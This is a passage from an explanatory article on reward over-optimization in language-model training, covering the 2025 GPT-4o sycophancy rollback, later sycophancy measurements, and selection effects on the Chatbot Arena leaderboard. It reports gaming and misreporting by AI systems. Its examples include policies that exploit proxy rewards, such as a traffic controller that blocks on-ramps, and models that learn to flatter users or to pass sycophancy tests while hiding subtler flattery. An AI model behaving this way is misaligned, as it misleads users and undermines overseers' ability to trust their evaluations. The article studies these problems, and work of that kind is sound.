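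The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. A policy that initially gives an answer once in a trillion tries will almost certainly never produce it during training, so the algorithm can't reinforce it directly. Training could still reach that answer gradually, through a series of less extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both keep growing, which would make real gains possible.

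They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on KL divergence. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severely. Once the model reaches the limit, it can raise its score by exploiting more severely, but only if it exploits less often or lowers the quality of its ordinary answers. They expect quality to fall. This is plausible, but it is a verbal argument about a toy model.

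A developer could also cap the score. With a cap of 2 in the three-answer example, the nonsense scores no higher than the excellent answer, and the true value at β = 0.5 rises from 0.25 to 1.83. But a cap also hides real differences above it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developer capped its reward.

### Tails in real reward models

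Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion, to each score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

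Samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-billion events, so they also used an algorithm that searches for token sequences with high scores. The best one it found scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.026 points. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence, according to the formula for best-of-n.

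This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the extreme version of the problem didn't affect these two models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the score, which only suggests what the tail of the error looks like. Later reward models may also behave differently.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the theory predicts that more optimization never hurts, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. Gao and colleagues' reasoning about noise also suggests this.

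Dependence between the error and the true value can do damage even when the score is right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get a score with a random error of standard deviation 2, and all other answers get an exact score. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the average true value under extreme selection as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the noisily scored answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either value, the average stops rising as selection gets stronger.

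### Limiting a different distance

An agent that acts many times can end up far from the reference policy through small changes at each step. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance per step of making a mistake it can't undo, and training raises that to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 per step, but the chance of making the mistake within 200 steps rises from 18% to 87%.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore limits changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. It also replaces KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages P/Q − 1 instead of the logarithm of P/Q. An answer that has become a thousand times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average.

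Under a χ² limit, an answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows linearly with its score, not exponentially as under a KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the policy can give the excellent answer 98.8% of the time, nonsense 1.2% of the time, and the plain answer never, for a true value of 1.98. With a KL penalty that allows the same KL divergence (0.93), the policy gives nonsense 18% of the time, and the true value is 1.38.

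A χ² limit also blocks the heavy-tail trick in many cases. A policy can raise the average score by at most √χ² times the score's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example with tail 1/t³, the trick needs a χ² divergence of about 10,000 at t = 100 and a million at t = 10,000, so rarer exploits require more divergence. The protection disappears if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

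Laidlaw and colleagues count a score as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy reaches. Reward hacking, in their definition, is when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. They prove that, measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

If r is 0.8, the score has risen by 1.2 and χ² is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.44. If χ² is 4 instead, the formula no longer guarantees any increase in the true reward.

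They tested their method on five tasks, each with a proxy known to cause trouble. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. A policy trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, which let cars already on the highway go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

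| Task | Reference policy | No constraint | KL penalty on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
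| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Either constraint was far better than none. On insulin dosing, where a slightly smaller dose each time leads to very unhealthy glucose levels, the KL penalty on actions brought no gain over the reference policy, while the χ² limit closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. Most of that improvement came from measuring distance by occupancy rather than by actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The choice of χ² mattered more in the tomato task, where the KL penalty on occupancy reached only 6.86.

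The chatbot result is the weakest. A chatbot that answers once takes only one action, so the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent and the only change left is from KL to χ². That change added 0.13 to the true reward, about half the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose not to train on because a policy could exploit it too. They expect occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, which are more like the insulin controller than a single-answer chatbot is.

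They also picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. The χ² methods worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poorly chosen strength should do less harm with them.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the earlier guarantee weak. They train the policy against the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy, and derive a tighter bound. In the example with a score gain of 1.2 and χ² of 2, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.44 to 0.51. Both bounds reach zero at the same point, so they certify the same policies as improvements. The new bound does change which policy training prefers, and Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method on five tasks. Both methods need a value for r, which a developer has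 to estimate from trusted judgements of the reference policy's behaviour.

### Staying where the reward model was trained

The reference policy is only a stand-in for the region where the reward model is reliable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to model that region directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If it gives a token in the policy's answer a probability below 1 in 10,000, the algorithm assigns the minimum value to the answer from that token on.

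To check the idea, they compared the proxy's preferences with those of a gold reward model in three training runs. The two agreed 72–76% of the time on answers made only of familiar tokens, but 58–62% of the time on answers with at least one unfamiliar token, where guessing would give 50%. Answers with unfamiliar tokens became more common as training went on.

They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.77, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. With their method, the gold reward kept rising for all three proxies, while with most of the alternatives it peaked and then declined. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy, whichever strength they tried. Their method avoided the decline at larger KL distances.

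They also ran a test without a gold model, using GPT-4o to compare answers. After 158 training steps, GPT-4o chose their policy's answers over the starting model's 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on an ensemble's lowest score and 46.8% for one trained with no constraint. The test did not include a KL penalty for comparison, and GPT-4o's judgments have their own biases.

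Cutoffs between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million worked, but progress was slower at 1 in 1,000 and at 1 in 10 million. A cutoff that is too strict gives good but unusual wording no credit, and one that is too loose lets strange answers through.

### Less pressure or a better measure?

One way to tell whether a constraint weakens optimization or improves the measure is to compare the gold reward of policies at the same distance from the reference policy. If the constraint only weakens optimization, the policy stops earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, as Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty. If it improves the measure, the gold reward is higher at the same distance. By this test, Dai and colleagues' method mostly improves the measure. It replaces the reward model's score with the minimum score wherever the reward model is least reliable, then lets the policy move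 further from the reference. If the nonsense in the three-answer example contained unfamiliar tokens, the method would remove it, and the true value would approach 2 as β fell.

A χ² limit combines the two remedies. It reduces the influence of extreme scores without changing the scores themselves. This helps when the overrated answers are rare under the reference policy.

All these constraints are much less useful when the overrated answers are common. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 50% of the time, an excellent one 30% and a flattering but useless one 20%. Their true values are 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 53% and the average true value falls from 1.10 to 0.76. Flattery would also increase under a χ² limit, and a check for unfamiliar tokens wouldn't catch it, because such answers would be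 common in the training data. Here the score is negatively correlated with the true value, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't count it as a proxy. The developer has to correct the reward model or not use it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance when optimization will start to do harm, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They add that training wouldn't fully achieve even a perfectly specified objective, because models, data and computing power are finite. The argument supports caution but leaves open what to limit and how tightly. The heavy-tail theorem shows that a limit on KL divergence may not be enough. A limit on the proxy score can fail too. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the proxy score near the level where the gold reward had peaked in earlier runs, and the gold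 reward kept changing even though the proxy score stayed there.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

Laidlaw and colleagues call the KL penalty "industry-standard" for training on human preferences and recommend replacing it. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, and they think this would probably bring little true value if errors are heavy-tailed. Dai and colleagues keep a KL penalty alongside their own rule in their published algorithm because the two are compatible.

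These descriptions come from research papers from 2024 and early 2025, not from developers' reports on their own models, so they are weak evidence of what companies do with their largest models in 2026. The formula for the penalized policy suggests that relaxing the penalty is less risky where a program checks the answer than where a reward model predicts what people would like, because a smaller β lets the policy exploit scoring errors more. That matches Lambert's remark that training on checkable answers has different best practices for regularization, though he doesn't say that developers drop the penalty.

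## GPT-4o and the weight given to users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

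OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

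### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what that signal measures.

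The two accounts leave some doubt about how new it was to train on thumbs data. The first describes learning from this data as a normal part of training, while the second calls it an additional signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. He thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

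Users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading it, when they know how it made them feel but often don't know whether the advice was good. The ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user can also give one because the model correctly told her she was mistaken.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already described this risk in a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained to satisfy a model of human preferences. During training, the assistant became more sycophantic in its feedback on users' work and in its answers to questions. A third form of sycophancy, mimicking users' mistakes, showed no clear trend.

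### How one more signal shifts the balance

Neither account gives the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user shows the model a poor business plan. Before training, the model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the formula for the penalized policy gives these results:

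| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Candid answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 62.2% |

The weight on the primary signal never changes, but its influence shrinks because training responds to the difference between the two answers' total scores. The primary signal gives the candid answer a lead of 0.4, and each 0.5 increase in the weight on the thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.15. The first increase raises the share of flattering answers by about 6 percentage points, and the last raises it by 35.

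This could explain why changes that looked harmless one at a time did damage together. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and it says each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. Suppose the changes to memory and to the data each also cut the candid answer's lead by 0.15. Any one of the three alone would then raise the share of flattering answers to 7.6%, and all three together would raise it to 62.2%.

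A weight cap would help only if it accounted for how much each signal varies. A thumbs weight of 0.25 is 20% of the total, but if the two answers' thumbs scores differed by 2 points instead of 0.3, the thumbs signal would favour the flattering answer by 0.5, more than the 0.4 by which the primary signal favours the other answer.

Weakening optimization in general would have helped only in the last row. Halving β to 0.05 doubles the optimization pressure on the whole mix. This cuts flattery from 27% to 12% in the third row, where the candid answer still has the higher total, but raises it from 62% to 73% in the last row. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers.

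Some experimental evidence also supports the favourable case. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), the answers that the Starling reward model scored highest were less sycophantic when it had more candidates to choose from. One suggested reason is that Starling learned only from synthetic preferences, so it may not have picked up people's taste for agreement. Adding a sycophancy penalty to the reward reduced sycophancy further.

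### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

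The update had good scores, but a few people had a bad impression of it, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI released it because the users who tried the model had responded well, and now says this was the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this update. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because the update had trained the model to earn users' approval, its approval rate was likely to be good whether or not its answers had improved. Filippas and colleagues avoided this problem by checking star ratings against written comments. The closest thing OpenAI had to such a check was its testers' impressions.

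It's easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers usually have such doubts, blocking every release that feels slightly off would also stop many improvements.

### Sorting the remedies

OpenAI announced many changes in the two accounts. The table groups the main ones by whether they reduce optimization pressure, improve the measure or add a check outside the reward.

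| Remedy | Type |
|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | Lower pressure |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | Lower pressure on quick reactions, and a better measure |
| Refine training to steer the model away from sycophancy | Better measure, if it changes what the reward favours |
| Test for sycophancy before each release | Outside check, unless the score enters training |
| Let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good | Outside check |
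| Rely more on expert testers | Outside check |
| Invite volunteers to try some models early | Outside check |
| Edit the system prompt | None of these |
| Offer several personalities | None of these |

The rollback was the quickest complete remedy. It removed the thumbs signal's effect without anyone having to know exactly how the signal had caused the problem, but it also removed whatever was good about the other changes. It couldn't tell OpenAI how to train the next model. The edit to the system prompt was faster still, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that such edits have less effect than changes to training. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports safety tests of a model.)

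Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI should want, but much harder to turn into a reward. If a user has a hundred conversations in a month and then says she is satisfied, the company can't easily tell which answers made her so. Someone who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may also report high satisfaction.

An experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives some reason to think that asking users a more considered question would help. The 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investing and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a version prompted to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The ordinary version was already sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its level of sycophancy may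 have been close to what users like best. They didn't test thumbs buttons, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation.

Offering several personalities lets users who dislike flattery avoid it, but it doesn't help users who want flattery and would be better off without it.

### Did flattery fall?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after training it specifically to be less sycophantic. For this training, OpenAI used conversations like those in real traffic, scored each answer for sycophancy and made that score part of the reward. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o.

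The agreement between the two results is encouraging, since the fast model's offline score was 64% lower. But OpenAI had trained the model against the same kind of score, so the test was no longer independent. If the scorer missed some forms of flattery, training could have left them unchanged or made them more common.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had another model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT, with research assistants copying the messages into the ordinary chat interface. Two research assistants graded each conversation. ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, based on a severity-weighted count of sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, escalating the conversation and giving harmful advice. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly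 one instance of sycophancy per turn and pushed back less often than it flattered.

This is good evidence that sycophancy really fell in these conversations, because nobody trained the model on Kirgis and colleagues' grades. However, the test used only 14 opening prompts, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across behaviours). It also compared two different models, so the new sycophancy reward may not explain the whole difference.

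Making GPT-5 less sycophantic may also have made it less warm. Kirgis and colleagues cite press reports from August 2025 of a backlash against its colder replies and of OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back. A reward that only penalizes sycophancy gives the same score to a candid, kind answer and a candid, cold one.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test that scores sycophancy and coldness separately. A simulated user puts pressure on the model over five messages, for example by insisting or by mentioning personal difficulties. A judge model then checks whether the model yielded without good reason, and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and left decisions to the user. The eight widely used models they tested were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell and coldness rose. GPT-6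 Astra's rate of failing to respond appropriately to the user's feelings and choices rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, which would be an increase from 1 to 17 of the 110 scenarios designed to test this.

The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, and instructing a model in a prompt differs from rewarding it in training. But the result shows how a developer could lower a sycophancy score while making the model worse in a way the score doesn't measure. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore improve the measure more than a stricter sycophancy test would.

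### What later models show

After GPT-5, OpenAI's published tests shifted to related but more serious problems. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and for mental health. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said that replies falling short of its standards in such conversations had dropped by 65–80%.

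OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives no sycophancy score. Both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. In measurements on real traffic, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor and GPT-5.1 Instant possibly did worse. OpenAI explains that its offline tests use conversations close to a worst case, while its online measurements show how common bad replies are but have wide error bars when those replies are rare.

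The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't include a sycophancy score either. OpenAI reports that declines on emotional reliance were not statistically significant, that online tests showed no increase in undesirable replies, and that it would continue monitoring after release. In *GPT 5.5*, which discusses the related GPT-5.5 model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that such measures only record whether a reply violated a policy. A model can constantly flatter users without breaking a rule about mental health, so these cards don't show whether ordinary flattery continued to fall.

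Evidence from other companies is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. An audit of Google's models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically reliable but small, and 3.0 scored about the same as 2.0.

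*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic ran roughly 4,000 investigations of each model, but the difference is under 2% of the scale, and the company was testing its own models.

### Flattery that approval didn't cause

If training on people's approval caused most sycophancy, removing that signal should remove most of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three families of models whose developers had released the versions from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each family, for nine comparisons in all. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be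 after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The largest rise in agreement with users' stated opinions at any later stage came when one of the models, OLMo 3, moved on to training with checkable answers. Its agreement rate went from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewarding only correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee less flattery on questions that have no correct answer.

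*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also found that most of the models it measured were sycophantic before post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, and that later stages sometimes raised the level and sometimes lowered it. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's account of the April update. The open models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from a new signal based on live users' reactions. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o and withdrew the more sycophantic one, which returned ChatGPT to its earlier, nonzero level of sycophancy.

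Changing the approval signals is only one possible remedy. Yang and colleagues recommend also changing the text and example answers that models learn from earlier in training. Pulipaka and colleagues caution that even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy, and that no fix during training has yet been established.

### A signal that nobody trains on

The closest AI counterpart to formative use is a score that developers look at but never include in the reward. Unlike a teacher reading her students' ratings, a language model doesn't see the score, so only its developers can act on it.

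OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score instead of keeping its sycophancy test out of the reward. This was a reasonable way to improve the measure, since the earlier mix of signals had under-penalized flattery, but it made the score less useful as a check. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz worries that a model trained against obvious flattery will learn subtler flattery, which people find harder to notice. He accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement on GPT-4o's behavior, and his concern is about the longer term.

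OpenAI said in September 2026 that during reinforcement learning, its automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Leaving a sycophancy test's score out of the reward isn't enough if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. Suppose each new version has a 20% chance of being candid and passing the test, an 8% chance of flattering in ways the test misses, and a 72% chance of failing. If the developer trains one version and keeps the old model when it fails, she has an 8% chance of releasing a hidden flatterer. If she retrains until a version passes, the chance is 8/28, or 29%. A passing model has the same 29% chance of being a hidden flatterer under either policy, but with retraining she always releases a model that passed.

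In practice the odds would probably get worse with each attempt. She would study the failures and fix those examples, which is easier than changing the model's general tendency. A sycophancy test that can block a release, which OpenAI promised in May 2025, creates the same pressure because the team has a strong reason to pass it.

One defence is to write new tests after training. OpenAI says in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it has clarified which of its alignment evaluations it built after training, and warns that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A developer can also use one set of tests to find problems and save another for the final decision. If the second set leads to retraining, the developer needs a third set for that decision.

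Outside researchers can run tests that the developer has never seen, but their results may go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of GPT-5, run through OpenAI's programming interface, with a benchmark's results from August. Under the same model name, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and about the reverse in October. They also found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through that interface than in the ordinary chat window. Outside tests of ChatGPT therefore have to cover what users see and be repeated whenever OpenAI changes the model.

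## The Chatbot Arena leaderboard and repeated submissions

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare two language models without knowing which they are and vote for the better one. Many developers cite it as outside evidence of a model's quality. The research group LMSYS launched it in spring 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors write new questions every day, so developers can't prepare for them as they could for a fixed test. Developers can still tune a model to voters' preferences, and a high rank brings enough publicity to make that worthwhile.

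### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees two answers side by side. She votes for the better one, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models also use to turn comparisons into scores. Beating a strong model raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

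According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Arena scales the results to the range of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On such a scale, which *ProReviewer* (2026) also uses, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that model A beats model B is therefore

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

If model A is rated 1,300 and model B is rated 1,200, A should win 64% of their decisive votes. A should win 76% against a model rated 1,100, even if voters have never compared the two.

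Voters can't inflate every rating at once, as employers did in the online labour market, because raising one model means lowering another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, so voters became harsher. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This is good evidence that comparisons are robust to drifting standards, but it doesn't address tuning, because these models never changed.

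### Allowing for length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 the operators added terms to the rating formula to correct for style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The terms account for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The length term divides the difference by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. A model's rating then estimates how often it would win if both answers had the same style.

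Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
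| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first, but some lower-ranked models moved a long way. Claude 3 Opus ranked anywhere from 8th to 14th depending on which features the operators controlled for, so the correction involves a judgement about what counts as style.

In April 2025 the operators added controls for emoji count and tone, using another AI model to classify tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues report that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That raw win rate also reflects other differences between the answers, and the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length. With tone controlled, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Emojis made almost no difference.

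These controls rely on ordinary user votes, not on an experiment that varied style at random. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction lowers the model's score for a real strength. The operators acknowledged this and said they planned randomized trials. The controls also miss unmeasured features, such as a confident manner.

Votes also fail to reflect mistakes that voters don't notice. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes preference votes as only a weak constraint on factual correctness, honesty and safety. Adjusting for response length won't correct the vote of a visitor who can't tell that a date is wrong.

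### Testing many variants and publishing one

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter it under an anonymous label and see how voters rate it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used this option in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of its models less often than expected.

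"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 from January to March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images, making 43 in total. Reka, a start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

Private testing also gives developers more user prompts to train on. Cohere's share of Arena prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena prompts scored by an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

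*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the gain from picking the best variant. Its summary of findings says ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, but its main text says 20 variants add about 50. As in the hiring example, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. The two results therefore imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores. The simulation shows that selection raises the published score, but the size of the gain depends on how much the variants' scores are assumed to vary.

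Their live test is more informative. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point lead corresponds to winning 55% of decisive votes under the formula above.

The scores for the identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from it.

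### A cap on submissions is a cap on n

Choosing among private variants is best-of-n with the voters as scorer, so limiting the number of variants limits n.

Suppose a developer's variants differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, and differ just as much in appeal unrelated to quality, such as a cheerful tone. A rating based on about 1,200 votes also has a sampling error of 10 points. If quality, unrelated appeal and sampling error are independent, each contributes equally to the winner's lead over the average variant.

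| Source of the lead | Best of 3 | Best of 27 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in the early votes | 4.9 | 11.5 | Fades with fresh votes |
| Appeal unrelated to quality | 4.9 | 11.5 | Remains |
| Real quality | 4.9 | 11.5 | Remains |
| Total | 14.7 | 34.6 | |

A cap of three variants removes more than half of each part of the score gain, including the real improvement in quality. Collecting new votes after release removes only the luck and keeps the improvement in quality. Neither remedy separates appeal from quality, because doing so requires a better measure. If the more appealing variants are also less accurate, choosing among more of them could make the released model worse.

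The number of variants a developer tries overstates the selection pressure when the variants resemble one another. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that a developer who chooses among 27 related variants needs as large a lead to be convincing as one who chooses among 5 to 19 independent variants. Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how similar they are. On a different leaderboard, based on fixed tests, Yang and Chen found that only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were large enough to rule out chance, even before allowing for hidden variants.

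Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. A developer could still test 27 by submitting three at a time over nine rounds. It could also use its own raters to choose which variants to submit. Their other main proposal, permanently publishing every score, would do more to expose repeated submissions, because readers could count the attempts on the leaderboard.

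*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes another option, a statistical correction that removed most of the selection bias when researchers chose models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Such a correction could be applied to private variants only if the operators disclosed them or made the adjustment themselves.

### The operators' reply

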